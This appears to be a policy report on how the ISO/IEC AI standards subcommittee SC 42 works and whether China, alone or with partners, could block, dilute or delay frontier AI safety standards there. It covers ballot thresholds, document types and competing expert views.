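# China and the consensus rules of the international AI standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

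## What the committee is and how a standard passes through it

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the committee in which the Geneva-based International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards for artificial intelligence. Countries join through their national standards organisations and have one vote each. Delegates try to settle a draft by consensus before it goes to a vote. China has taken part from the beginning and hosted the committee's first meeting. The United States, its main rival in AI, runs the secretariat. How far one unwilling member could obstruct international standards on the most dangerous AI systems depends largely on who may propose a standard, who writes it, and who votes on it at each stage.

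### How a voluntary document acquires force

A technical standard is a document in which experts set out an agreed way of doing something, such as sizing shipping containers, defining machine learning terms, or managing the risks of a company's AI products. ISO and IEC cannot make anyone follow their standards, and ignoring one is not in itself illegal.

Standards get their force from outside the committee, much of it from trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or unsuitable for their aims. A government that departs from one may have to defend its rule to its trading partners. The WTO committee for that agreement has six principles for judging whether a standard counts as international, including openness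 and consensus. ISO and IEC wrote their common rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, to safeguard those principles (ISO/IEC, 2026). They could not easily solve a problem with China by excluding it, partly because a standard written by a few like-minded states would have a weaker claim to count as international.

Legislators also use standards to avoid writing engineering detail into statutes. In the European Union, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has requested and formally cited, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The EU's AI Act relies on this presumption, and the European committee CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 drafts the harmonised standards for AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up a group in 2022 to look for projects that the two committees could develop together.

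A ministry or a bank can refuse any supplier that isn't certified to a standard. An accredited auditor issues the certificate after checking the supplier against the standard's requirements. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, works this way and covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, among the committee's new publications. It sets requirements for the auditors themselves. Singapore has adopted 42001 as a national standard and runs an accreditation programme for it, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint release by IMDA, the country's digital regulator, and Enterprise Singapore, its enterprise agency.

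### ISO, IEC, JTC 1 and SC 42

ISO sets standards for most industries, and IEC sets them for electrical and electronic technology. Computing fell within both remits, so in 1987 they formed a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. It now divides its work among subcommittees, such as SC 27 for information security and SC 42 for AI.

JTC 1 created SC 42 by a resolution at its 2017 plenary (a full meeting of the national delegations) in Vladivostok, and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. The new committee first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. The delegates took over an older JTC 1 group's work on big data. They also asked for a change to the committee's remit, which had excluded "societal concerns", and ISO's management board agreed. The change mattered because SC 42 has since published on bias, ethics and impact assessment, subjects that would have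 been hard to reconcile with the exclusion.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, holds the secretariat of SC 42 and of its parent committee, JTC 1. ISO lists Diab's term as chair as running until the end of 2027. The Directives bar anyone from chairing the same committee for more than nine years in total, so SC 42 will then need a new chair. ANSI, as secretariat, nominates the candidate, and the members of JTC 1 approve or reject the nomination.

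Participating members (P-members) take an active part and must vote, while observing members (O-members) receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. ISO counted 31 P-members and 16 O-members in December 2020, when SC 42 had published six standards. By September 2025, the committee reported 49 P-members and 26 O-members, 40 published documents, 61 active projects and more than 800 individual experts. With 49 P-members, each country has less weight than it would have had among 31.

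The drafting happens in working groups, of which SC 42 has five of its own:

- WG 1 handles foundations such as terminology and management systems.
- WG 2 handles data.
- WG 3 handles trustworthiness, which takes in robustness, bias and risk.
- WG 4 collects use cases and writes guidance on applications.
- WG 5 handles computational methods, and had a Chinese convenor when JTC 1 last listed the officers in November 2024.

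SC 42 shares six more with other committees. They cover software engineering and testing, health, functional safety (keeping machinery safe when something fails), language processing, conformity assessment and finance.

Delegations meet in plenary twice a year. The latest plenary with a public account is the seventeenth, held in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026. The hosts, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including Chinese and American ones, and used the meeting to promote their own proposal for a standard on testing generative AI. If the usual schedule holds, the next plenary will be in autumn 2026. Plenaries are mostly uncontentious. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from Versailles, contains 34 resolutions and a note that delegates passed them unanimously unless otherwise marked.

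### Countries vote, experts write

A country acts in SC 42 on two levels, and accounts of "Chinese influence" in standards often run them together.

National bodies hold the votes. A national body is the one organisation that represents its country in ISO or IEC, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and SAC for China. Each country has one vote in a joint committee, so SAC's vote counts the same as that of Ireland's NSAI, regardless of the size of each country's industry. If a P-member fails to vote on a formal ballot, headquarters sends it a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. Each national body normally decides its position in a mirror committee, a national committee that follows the international one's work. China's mirror of SC 42 is SAC/TC28/SC42.

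Experts in the working groups write the first draft of the text. P-members and certain outside organisations with "liaison" status appoint these experts, who then formally act in a personal capacity and not as delegates. They may not be very independent in practice. ISO/IEC recommend that experts stay in close contact with whoever appointed them and report on opinions in the group, and an expert whose employer or government cares about the outcome is unlikely to ignore that interest in meetings. The distinction still matters, because a country with 40 experts in a working group has 40 people who can argue and draft there but only one vote in the ballot.

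Companies cannot join SC 42 directly, so an engineer from Google or Huawei joins a working group through a national body or a liaison organisation. SC 42's liaisons include the European Commission, the OECD and MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks. The most active category of liaison may comment, send experts and propose new standards, but no liaison can vote.

Both levels work towards consensus, which here means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The process must try to take every view into account, but agreement need not be unanimous. Opposition counts as sustained when an important part of the interests concerned raises it in a minuted meeting and maintains it. The committee's leaders must then try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they need not succeed, and ISO/IEC say that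 sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

### From proposal to publication

Until this month SC 42 worked from the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, and a separate JTC 1 supplement, while ISO and IEC each had their own supplements. The 2026 edition replaced all of these with one set of rules. ISO (2026) set its publication for 1 July and its entry into force for 5 October. Older descriptions of SC 42's procedure may therefore be wrong in some details.

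In this report, a *frontier AI safety standard* is any standard that deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, for example through tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds of acceptable risk or safeguards. To illustrate how a standard passes through the committee, suppose that BSI wants one that sets out a method for testing whether a model can break into computer networks without human help.

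BSI could begin with a preliminary work item, a place in the committee's programme for subjects that are not yet ready for development. The committee would have to agree to open it, and it would lapse after 24 months if it had not progressed. Or BSI could go straight to a *new work item proposal*, the formal request to start a standard. In the proposal, BSI must justify the project, explain how it fits SC 42's business plan, name a project leader and include a first draft or at least an outline. The chair and secretariat check the proposal and may add comments. Then the P-members vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks.

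They decide two things at once, namely whether SC 42 should do this work and which of them will supply experts for it. A proposal that everyone likes and nobody will staff does not go ahead. (The voting thresholds, here and later, are the subject of their own section.)

If the proposal passes, the project goes to a working group, perhaps the joint one on software testing. The project leader manages the work and reports to the convenor, who runs the group. SC 42 may also appoint a project editor to maintain the text. Experts debate the working draft until they reach consensus. The convenor, project leader and project editor have some influence over the wording that ballot results don't show.

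The secretariat then sends the text to all P-members and O-members as a *committee draft* for comment, not a vote, usually for eight weeks and at most 16. This is the main point at which national positions enter the text. One national body might object that the test would teach attackers something, and another that it is too expensive for small laboratories. SC 42 has to respond to every comment. If there are deep disagreements, the group revises the draft and circulates it again, and the rules set no fixed number of rounds. The chair judges when consensus exists, and can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

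The *enquiry draft* goes next to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those that never joined SC 42, for a 12-week vote. A national body that votes against must give technical reasons, and one that votes in favour may not make its vote conditional on changes. A body that wants changes badly enough therefore has a reason to vote no. The working group deals with the comments. If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes directly to publication.

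Otherwise the revised text becomes the *final draft*, and all the national bodies have six weeks to vote again. Nobody can change the substance at this stage. If the vote fails, SC 42 may rework the text, publish it as a lesser kind of document or cancel the project. If it succeeds, headquarters publishes an International Standard within six weeks, and any ISO or IEC member may reissue it as a national standard.

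Headquarters cancels a project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

### Four kinds of document

Instead of an International Standard, BSI could aim for one of the three other types of document that ISO and IEC publish, each of which has a shorter process and is easier to get approved.

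| Document | May it contain requirements? | When a committee uses it | Shortest route | Who votes on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | The subject is settled enough for worldwide agreement | Proposal, working draft, enquiry vote | All national bodies |
| Technical Specification | Yes | The subject is still developing, or an International Standard has stalled | Proposal, working draft, eight-week ballot | The committee's P-members |
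| Publicly Available Specification | Yes | The market needs something urgently | Committee decision, eight-week ballot | The committee's P-members |
| Technical Report | No | To publish information, such as a survey of current practice | Committee decision, working draft, eight-week ballot | The committee's P-members |

For safety, the most important distinction is between the Technical Report and the other document types. A requirement is a sentence with "shall" in it that an auditor can check. A Technical Report cannot contain requirements or even recommendations, so a company cannot fail to comply with one. The two kinds of specification can contain a full set of requirements, but they have less standing than an International Standard and are less permanent. A Publicly Available Specification lasts six years at most, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document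 or withdraw it.

Competing specifications on the same subject may also coexist, provided they do not conflict with an International Standard. A country that loses the argument over BSI's test method could therefore work on a competing specification instead of opposing BSI's.

### Block, dilute, delay

A member that disliked the imaginary standard could try to *block*, *dilute* or *delay* it. The standard is blocked if the proposal fails its ballot or the finished text fails its vote, so that the committee never starts or publishes it. Diluting it means letting it through with weaker content. For example, the "shall" in front of the network test might become "should", or the test might be removed, leaving only a duty to keep records. Delaying it means making it arrive later, for instance by raising enough objections to force another committee draft.

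In practice, delaying a standard can be hard to distinguish from blocking it. AI models change within months, so a test that arrives two or three generations late may measure abilities that no longer worry anyone, even if every vote succeeded. Motive is even harder to determine, because a national body that thinks BSI's test is bad science and one that wants no test at all can submit identical comments, and the committee has to answer both in the same way.

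## Three views of what China's participation means for safety standards

Very little published work directly addresses whether China could stop a frontier AI safety standard in SC 42. Most authors write about related subjects, such as China's rise across ISO and IEC, its companies' conduct in telecoms, or its diplomacy at the United Nations. They reach three broad conclusions. Some fear that a state that directs its companies, experts and votes can block or dilute standards its rivals need. Others answer that no country can stop a standard alone, and that the real drawback of an open committee is delay. The least worried see mostly ordinary engineering work, and expect a standard that China helped to write to reach more developers. Several authors hold more than one of these views.

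The worst stories about Chinese conduct come from ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecoms agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU's members are governments, and its procedures are looser than those of ISO and IEC, so claims about it may not hold for SC 42.

### A coordinated state can block or dilute a standard

The fear of obstruction is based on how China organises its standards work. SAC, which casts China's vote, is a government agency under the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). In Europe and the United States, industry and non-governmental bodies usually lead, according to a study of ISO, IEC and the ITU by Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations. Institutes attached to Chinese ministries develop many of the technical standards, and central and regional governments reportedly pay companies that lead international ones.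 China also runs about 870 mirror committees for ISO and IEC. It can therefore arrive with a single position, while the EU's member states each prepare their own and often split.

The important institute for AI is the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) reports that CESI holds the secretariats of China's mirror committee for SC 42 and of TC260, the national cybersecurity committee. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation from Beijing, reported that CESI vice-president Fan Kefeng led the 29 Chinese delegates at the JTC 1 plenary in Chengdu in November 2025. So CESI organises China's positions on AI standards and also helps to present them internationally.

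To win or defeat a ballot in SC 42, China would need allies. Clingendael argues that China finds some of them through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad. By September 2019 China had signed 90 agreements on standards cooperation with 52 countries and regions. Many of these countries cannot afford to develop their own standards, and once they adopt Chinese ones, they have a reason to support the same approach internationally. Clingendael adds that China can sometimes win over other members with a "bandwagon" strategy, and that European and other practitioners report aligned voting even though the rules do not allow it.

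One possible reason China would want to weaken a safety standard is that Chinese officials mean something else by safety. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing has so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. They point to a safety benchmark from a government think tank that scores models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. Zhu describes a TC260 standard on generative AI whose list of main security risks opens with violations of core socialist values. A delegation with this understanding of safety could dilute BSI's hypothetical test for network intrusion without opposing it, by proposing a broader standard in which the test was one item among many, next to content moderation. The proposal would look like a constructive contribution. However, Wong and Fedasiuk are writing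 about the UN and global AI governance, and Zhu about China's domestic standards, and neither source describes this happening in SC 42.

Many American policymakers believe that China takes part in order to control international standards and put America and its partners at a disadvantage, according to the Stimson Center, a US think tank. The Asia Society (2025) wrote that China's growing influence in ISO, the ITU and 3GPP (the body behind mobile network standards) lets it promote "closed, state-centric models". Encode, an American advocacy group that works on AI, calls standards a key area of national security and wants more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency.

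If they are right, SAC and a group of its partners would likely vote against an SC 42 proposal to test for dangerous capabilities, or the proposal would likely survive with its requirements softened into recommendations between the working draft and the enquiry draft.

There is good evidence that China coordinates its participants, but much weaker evidence that it obstructs standards. In the best-known case of manipulation, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had instructions to vote for a proposal from Huawei. Such instructions can help where each participant has a vote, but they would make no difference in SC 42, where SAC casts China's only vote. The Huawei case was also an attempt to get a Chinese proposal through, as were most of the other cases that writers cite. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* (2026), for example, mentions Chinese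 firms that helped to shape UN standards for facial recognition. These cases are not evidence that China blocks standards proposed by others.

Zhu also thinks Europeans exaggerate how much the Chinese state controls standard-setting. Academic institutes and private companies drafted the national AI standards that Zhu examined, while the state launched, supported and later supervised the work. Zhu calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". Companies that want to sell abroad may have little interest in fighting a foreign safety standard unless it would cost them money.

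### No country can stop a standard alone, and the cost is time

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) make the best-known case against alarm in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, which covers standards bodies in general. They argue that experts have to persuade one another before a text moves forward, and that each participant's voting power shrinks as a committee grows. Most standards are also voluntary, so if somebody did force a bad one through, companies would mostly ignore it, as many already ignore ITU-T standards.

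Sheehan and Feldgoise tested the charge of manipulation against 15 submissions that American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST. Only one submission described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Standards professionals told them much the same in private. They call their conclusion tentative and caution that companies may have kept quiet in the submissions for fear of retaliation in China or an excessive reaction in Washington.

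At Congress's request, NIST commissioned an independent study of the same question, Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022). Exovera belongs to a defence contractor and works for the US national security community, so it had no obvious motive to play down a Chinese threat. It reported that the vast majority of industry experts and other participants thought the rules of ISO and IEC strong enough to keep China, or anyone else, from exerting outsized influence in a systemic way. They made an exception for ITU-T. Exovera still recommended careful monitoring of JTC 1 subcommittees and working groups on emerging technologies, a description that fits SC 42.

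China held 373 secretariats and convenorships across ISO in 2023, up from 21 in 1998, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), by Australia's United States Studies Centre. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84% of these posts, and China held fewer than its output of patents and scientific papers would suggest. The centre found no capture of ISO or IEC so far, but thought the risk could emerge later.

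These three works are less independent than they look, because all of them seem to rely partly on what American industry told NIST around 2021, before ChatGPT was released and SC 42 published its management standard. The respondents were thinking about technologies such as telecoms and connected devices, and had little reason to consider whether a government might want to stop a test for dangerous capabilities.

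Defenders of the system concede that it is slow. Sheehan and Feldgoise say that ISO puts due process far ahead of speed and that standards often take eighteen months to three years, or longer. China adds to the workload by subsidising companies for each proposal they submit to an international body. Experts soon reject the many weak ones, but must read them first. Clingendael, which worries much more about Chinese influence, heard the same complaint from practitioners.

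Some researchers would therefore move urgent standards work out of SC 42. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a study of possible safety treaties, reports an argument that government AI safety institutes could write standards faster than SC 42 because they have the expertise in house. Other countries might see those standards as less legitimate.

On this view, SC 42 would pass a frontier safety standard despite objections from Beijing, but the standard would be late, as it would have been without China. Excluding China would save little time, and the American and European standards experts whom Sheehan and Feldgoise cite think it would probably destroy the international standards system.

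Sheehan and Feldgoise have good grounds for saying that China usually can't push a bad standard through. But they don't address the worry for frontier safety, which is that China might block a good one. A consensus rule makes every standard hard to pass, which keeps out bad standards but also helps anyone who wants no standard. The final safeguard they cite, that industry can ignore a bad standard, doesn't help when none exists. A government could base its rules on another document, but it would lose part of the protection that trade law gives to rules based on international standards.

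"Alone" also matters a great deal in the claim that no country can stop a standard alone. Clingendael's argument is about China with partners.

### Ordinary technical work, and a standard that reaches more developers

Much of what Chinese delegates do is unremarkable. The professionals who spoke to Sheehan and Feldgoise said Chinese participants usually follow the norms. Some bring strong, well-funded proposals and others bring weak ones. At the Chengdu plenary, where Americans, Britons and Germans also took part, SESEC's list of the Chinese delegation's achievements began with a new group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain), which poses no obvious threat to safety standards.

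China's favourite example from SC 42's work is a standard it led, which sets out a process for managing the quality of data used in machine learning. In People's Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026) ("China-led AI standards: are they in use overseas?"), Fan of CESI says that EU bodies have adopted the standard and that it is now an important reference for assessing compliance there. CESI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a process for checking data is useful whoever drafted it.

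Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, and these models are cheap and spreading quickly. Wong and Fedasiuk count this spread among the dangers, since it may entrench Chinese standards. But it is also a reason to want Chinese developers to take part in setting safety standards, because a standard that only American and European laboratories followed would miss a large share of the models in use. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so testing before release matters even more for open models than for those that a company runs on its own servers.

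Some people in China want safety standards for their own reasons. Chinese experts formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that the association gives prominence to experts who seem genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and want common international standards to reduce them. Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu also joined Microsoft, Google and Meta to write security standards for large language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. Both examples come from outside SC 42. They make it less likely that Chinese experts would reject safety standards on principle, but they don't establish how SAC would vote.

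Sam Daws, an adviser to Oxford University's AI governance initiative, made a related case to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times in *China, West need to cooperate on setting global AI governing standards* (2026). He hopes for interoperable standards that would let a robot from one country work with an algorithm from another, and for Chinese contributions through UN agencies such as the ITU. The United States Studies Centre warns that if countries split into separate standards systems, trade will cost more and compliance with safety standards may fall everywhere.

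People who hold this view expect Chinese experts in SC 42 to work mostly on subjects where Chinese industry is strong, and to leave most safety proposals alone or help with them. They also expect Chinese developers to adopt the resulting standards more readily than standards written without Chinese experts.

That last expectation is the weak point. CESI's Jia Yijun told People's Daily that Chinese model companies can cite a China-led guideline on generative AI risks directly in their development, testing and compliance work, but didn't name one that does. Chinese developers answer first to domestic rules, and Sheehan and Feldgoise thought China's target of aligning 85% of its domestic standards with international ones unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Wider reach may also mean weaker standards. If SAC supports a standard only after the difficult tests have been removed, the standard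 will reach more developers, as some hope, but require less of each, as others fear.

### What Washington, Europe and Beijing say they want

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the United States intends to use its place in standard-setting bodies to advocate approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence," as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration also alleged Chinese interference in the rules and codes of conduct that international bodies propose, Just Security noted. However, Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* observed that the administration seemed more annoyed by "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct than by China.

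A US administration that dislikes burdensome rules might itself oppose a strict frontier safety standard, in which case China would not need to obstruct it. ANSI, a private organisation, casts the American vote, but it draws its positions from American companies, some of which would have to comply with the standard.

Washington can also set standards through market share, without a committee. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that exporting American chips, models and applications would help standardise AI around the world, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*. American officials were absent from the ITU's AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, while China sent a large delegation, according to Semafor. Wong and Fedasiuk, writing two months earlier, thought Washington's preference for light regulation might be changing after Anthropic announced that its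 Mythos model could exploit previously unknown software flaws on a large scale. They want the United States to take part in multilateral forums and shape them.

American business has long had a simpler position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) told NIST that the private sector should lead global standards development and that state-directed approaches, including China's, disrupt it. The Biden administration shared much of that outlook. Its 2023 strategy called good-faith engagement on technical merits the "lifeblood" of standards bodies, though the administration's later implementation plan offered incentives for Americans to take part.

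Europe treats standards more openly as an instrument of policy. According to the United States Studies Centre's summary, the European Commission's 2022 Standardisation Strategy ties standards to EU legislation and values and creates a hub to guide standards work across member states. Zhu expects Europeans to resist Chinese norms that look incompatible with those values. At the working level, however, relations are friendly. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European AI committee JTC 21, spoke at a standards forum in Shanghai in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC said that exchanges with CESI and China's SC 42 mirror committee explored possible cooperation on governance, testing and methods, and that JTC 21 would continue to engage with China. These standards organisations do not speak for the Commission, but their people would have to negotiate a text with SAC.

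China presents its aims as cooperative. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also of July 2025, calls for dialogue among national standards bodies and for building consensus through the international standards organisations, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Just Security noted that the document does not mention the United States. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 press conference at which SAMR said that China was turning its industrial experience into "global public goods" and had led the development of 78 international AI standards. SAMR also claimed that China had made the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. This is the guideline that Jia described, and it covers risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning (tampering with a model).

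Officials say more about advantage when they speak to domestic audiences. Sun Wei of SAMR told People's Daily that China had moved from active participation in SC 42 to leading, and that Chinese companies still struggle with certification abroad because countries' rules and standards differ. Exovera cites a 2014 speech in which Xi Jinping said he wanted China to help lay the foundations of a new economic arena and so help shape its "competition rules". China's 2021 national standards outline describes standards as a means to competitiveness and, less explicitly, to national security. When a Chinese expert became chair of a new IEC subcommittee on smart manufacturing, a Peking University professor said in Global Times that taking part "means having a say" (*Chinese expert elected inaugural chair of new IEC subcommittee on advanced manufacturing*, 2026).

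The way China rewards this work may be more informative than the speeches. According to Exovera, official documents measure success by counts such as posts held, Chinese standards turned into international ones, and international standards led. The largest subsidies go to experts and organisations that contribute to international standards. People seeking these rewards have good reason to submit proposals and nothing to gain from stopping BSI's. Political leaders could still order SAC to oppose a particular text, but the everyday incentives favour submitting many proposals, which is more likely to delay standards than to block them.

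In July 2026 China also launched an international AI organisation with Russia and 28 other countries. China Economic Review's *An AI alliance* (2026) describes its goal as taking the lead in creating AI standards. If the organisation produces serious standards, SAC will have somewhere else to take work that goes badly for it in SC 42. Members who value China's participation might then concede more than the vote count requires.

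### Where the views part

Clarifying a few facts about SC 42, such as how many national bodies it takes to vote a text down, would resolve much of the disagreement. If a small minority can do it, China needs only a handful of partners, and Clingendael's bandwagon is a serious concern. If it takes a large minority, Sheehan and Feldgoise have a stronger case, at least about formal ballots.

A draft can also lose content before anyone votes on it. Even Sheehan and Feldgoise, who defend the system, accept that the people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard. The question is whether a determined member can use the working groups, drafting posts and comment rounds to remove a requirement that most other members want, or whether the other experts would notice and restore it.

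The subjects of the projects China has led so far should also help distinguish between the views. Projects on data and computing would support the view that China's participation is ordinary engineering work, while control over terminology or risk management would give China more influence over what "safety" means in later standards. SAMR's total of 78 standards is not enough to tell which view is right, because it combines general AI standards with others on smart cities and water management.

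China may also have had nothing to obstruct. When SC 42 was new, DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* found no consensus on which aspects of AI needed standards. If no national body has proposed tests for dangerous capabilities, their absence from the committee's programme is not evidence about China's intentions.

Finally, everyone agrees that the process is slow but disagrees about why. If uncontroversial standards take as long as contested ones, most of the delay comes from the procedure. If China adds to the delay, the pattern would depend on how it does so. Many weak proposals would spread experts thinly across the whole programme, whereas deliberate obstruction would cause repeated drafts and objections on a few texts.

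## How many votes it takes to stop a standard

A proposal for a new SC 42 standard fails if more than a third of the P-members who vote oppose it. A finished draft can fail if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. China has one vote, cast by SAC, so if 36 countries voted, it would need 12 partners to defeat a proposal and at least nine to defeat a finished draft. Coalitions of roughly that size have formed in other JTC 1 committees, and one stopped a proposal from the US government. China has mostly been on the losing side of the best-known contested votes.

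### What each ballot requires

Only P-members vote on BSI's imaginary proposal for a network-intrusion test. BSI needs two-thirds of those who vote, and at least five of the countries that vote yes must promise to supply experts. Five is a low minimum for a committee of 49. If BSI gets its two-thirds but only three offers of experts, it has two weeks to request another four-week ballot to collect more. SC 42 can also ask the technical management board, which oversees the committees, to accept fewer than five if very few members have the necessary knowledge. That might apply here, because few countries have laboratories that build frontier models. But ISO/IEC also let a committee raise the minimum, which would make a specialised project harder to start.

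Abstentions never count. A vote against a proposal counts only if the national body gives a reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is valid. A vote against the enquiry draft or the final draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary has two weeks to contact the national body, and a dispute they can't settle goes to the technical management board. A government that disliked BSI's test for political reasons would therefore have to justify its vote least at the proposal stage.

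An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second condition also counts votes from national bodies that never joined SC 42. Any final draft must meet the same two conditions. ISO/IEC say the concept of sustained opposition does not apply to these votes, so a country that loses either ballot can't use it to override the result.

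Other documents need less support than an International Standard. A Technical Specification starts with the same proposal ballot, but P-members alone decide whether to publish it, by two-thirds of those voting. A Publicly Available Specification or a Technical Report needs only a simple majority of P-members, both to start and to publish, although five countries must supply experts for any that SC 42 writes itself. If the chair doubts there is consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of P-members may be enough to advance it.

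### A worked example

Suppose 36 P-members vote on BSI's proposal and nobody abstains. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, or 24, so it can pass with 12 negative votes but fails with 13. In general, if *n* P-members vote, a proposal fails once the negative votes exceed *n*/3.

If the project reaches the enquiry stage and only the same 36 countries vote, ten negative votes defeat the draft because they are more than a quarter of the total, even though 26 countries, or 72%, support it. It takes fewer votes to stop a standard at the end than at the beginning.

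Votes in favour from national bodies outside SC 42 can raise the number of opponents needed. Ten such votes would bring the total to 46, a quarter of which is 11.5, so opponents would need 12. With 12 or more outside votes in favour, the quarter test no longer helps opponents inside the committee, and they need 13 votes to exceed the one-third limit among P-members, as they did at the proposal stage.

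Countries outside the committee can also defeat a draft. If all 36 P-members vote for it and 13 outside countries vote against it, 13 of the 49 votes, or 26.5%, are negative. The draft then fails, provided the 13 countries submit technical comments.

The table gives the smallest number of negative votes that defeats each document, assuming only P-members vote and nobody abstains. The last column assumes all 49 members vote.

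| Ballot | Approval rule | 20 vote | 36 vote | 49 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal for an International Standard or Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and experts from five countries | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Enquiry draft or final draft | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Publication of a Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 7 | 13 | 17 |
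| Start or publication of a Publicly Available Specification or Technical Report | Simple majority of P-members voting | 10 | 18 | 25 |

P-members have a duty to vote, but abstaining fulfils it. A country that wants to please both China and the United States can therefore abstain, which helps whichever side is in the minority. If nine of the 36 countries abstained instead of voting yes, ten negative votes would defeat the proposal and seven would defeat the enquiry draft.

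As the committee has grown, however, the number of negative votes needed to stop a proposal has risen. With the 31 P-members that ISO counted in 2020, it would have taken 11 at full turnout, and it now takes 17.

### Supporters can choose an easier document

Ten to 12 votes against, out of 36, can defeat an International Standard, but defeating a Technical Specification takes 13. After a failed enquiry vote, the rules would let SC 42 put out a revised text as a draft Technical Specification, which would go straight to an eight-week publication ballot. BSI's requirements could survive intact that way, though in a document with less standing. SC 42 could also revise the draft and hold another eight-week enquiry vote, which might be enough if the draft had failed by one or two votes.

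A coalition of 13 to 17 members could also stop the Technical Specification. But a Publicly Available Specification, which may also contain requirements, would still pass with the votes of the other 19 to 23. If 60% of the committee wanted a test for dangerous capabilities, they could publish it this way for up to six years.

The quickest route for BSI would be to find a test another organisation has already published. SC 42 can adopt an outside document as a Publicly Available Specification, and the chair alone can decide to start the ballot. Members then have eight weeks to vote, and opponents need half the votes to stop it. Supporters of a frontier safety standard wouldn't need China or a third of the committee, but they would need a good published test whose owner agreed and committee leaders willing to use the route.

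Trade law gives such a specification less weight than an International Standard, so an opponent might accept it more readily, and regulators who want legal protection under the WTO agreement might find it less useful. A blocking minority too small to keep a text from being published could therefore still limit the text's authority.

### Who could reach these numbers

An older list of SC 42's participating members has 41 countries. Excluding Europe, Turkey, Israel, Singapore and the rich democracies elsewhere leaves 13 possible partners for China: Russia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, the Philippines, India, Ecuador, Rwanda, Uganda, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

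China and all 13 countries would together have 14 votes, exactly the number needed to defeat a proposal if all 41 countries voted. If even one of them did not vote against it, the proposal would pass. The 13 include India and the Philippines, which both have territorial disputes with China and little reason to follow its lead. Without those two, the coalition would have 12 votes, which is too few at the proposal stage. It would be enough at the enquiry stage, where 11 of 41 votes suffice, unless more than a handful of outside countries voted in favour.

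These assumptions are generous in supposing that Saudi Arabia and Ecuador would vote with China on a technical text because of their other dealings with it. The bandwagon that worries Clingendael would have to include nearly every country that could plausibly join it. SC 42 has also grown to 49 members since that list was made, so the share of members voting with China would have fallen unless many of the new members would side with it.

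The rules make discreet coordination harder but don't prevent it. ISO/IEC forbid proxy voting, so SAC can't collect the votes of partners who are too busy to take part. While a document is out for ballot, members may not formally discuss it at official meetings or use the organisations' IT tools to circulate their positions. But embassies can still lobby by telephone. A country may also join a committee at any time, so a state could encourage its partners to join SC 42 before an important vote.

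China has another option at the enquiry ballot, where every ISO and IEC member can vote. The AI organisation that China launched in July 2026 has 30 founding members. If 13 of them were outside SC 42 and voted against a draft on technical grounds, they could in theory block it even if all 36 P-members in the example supported it. The plan would be very conspicuous, and any sizeable number of outside votes in favour would defeat it.

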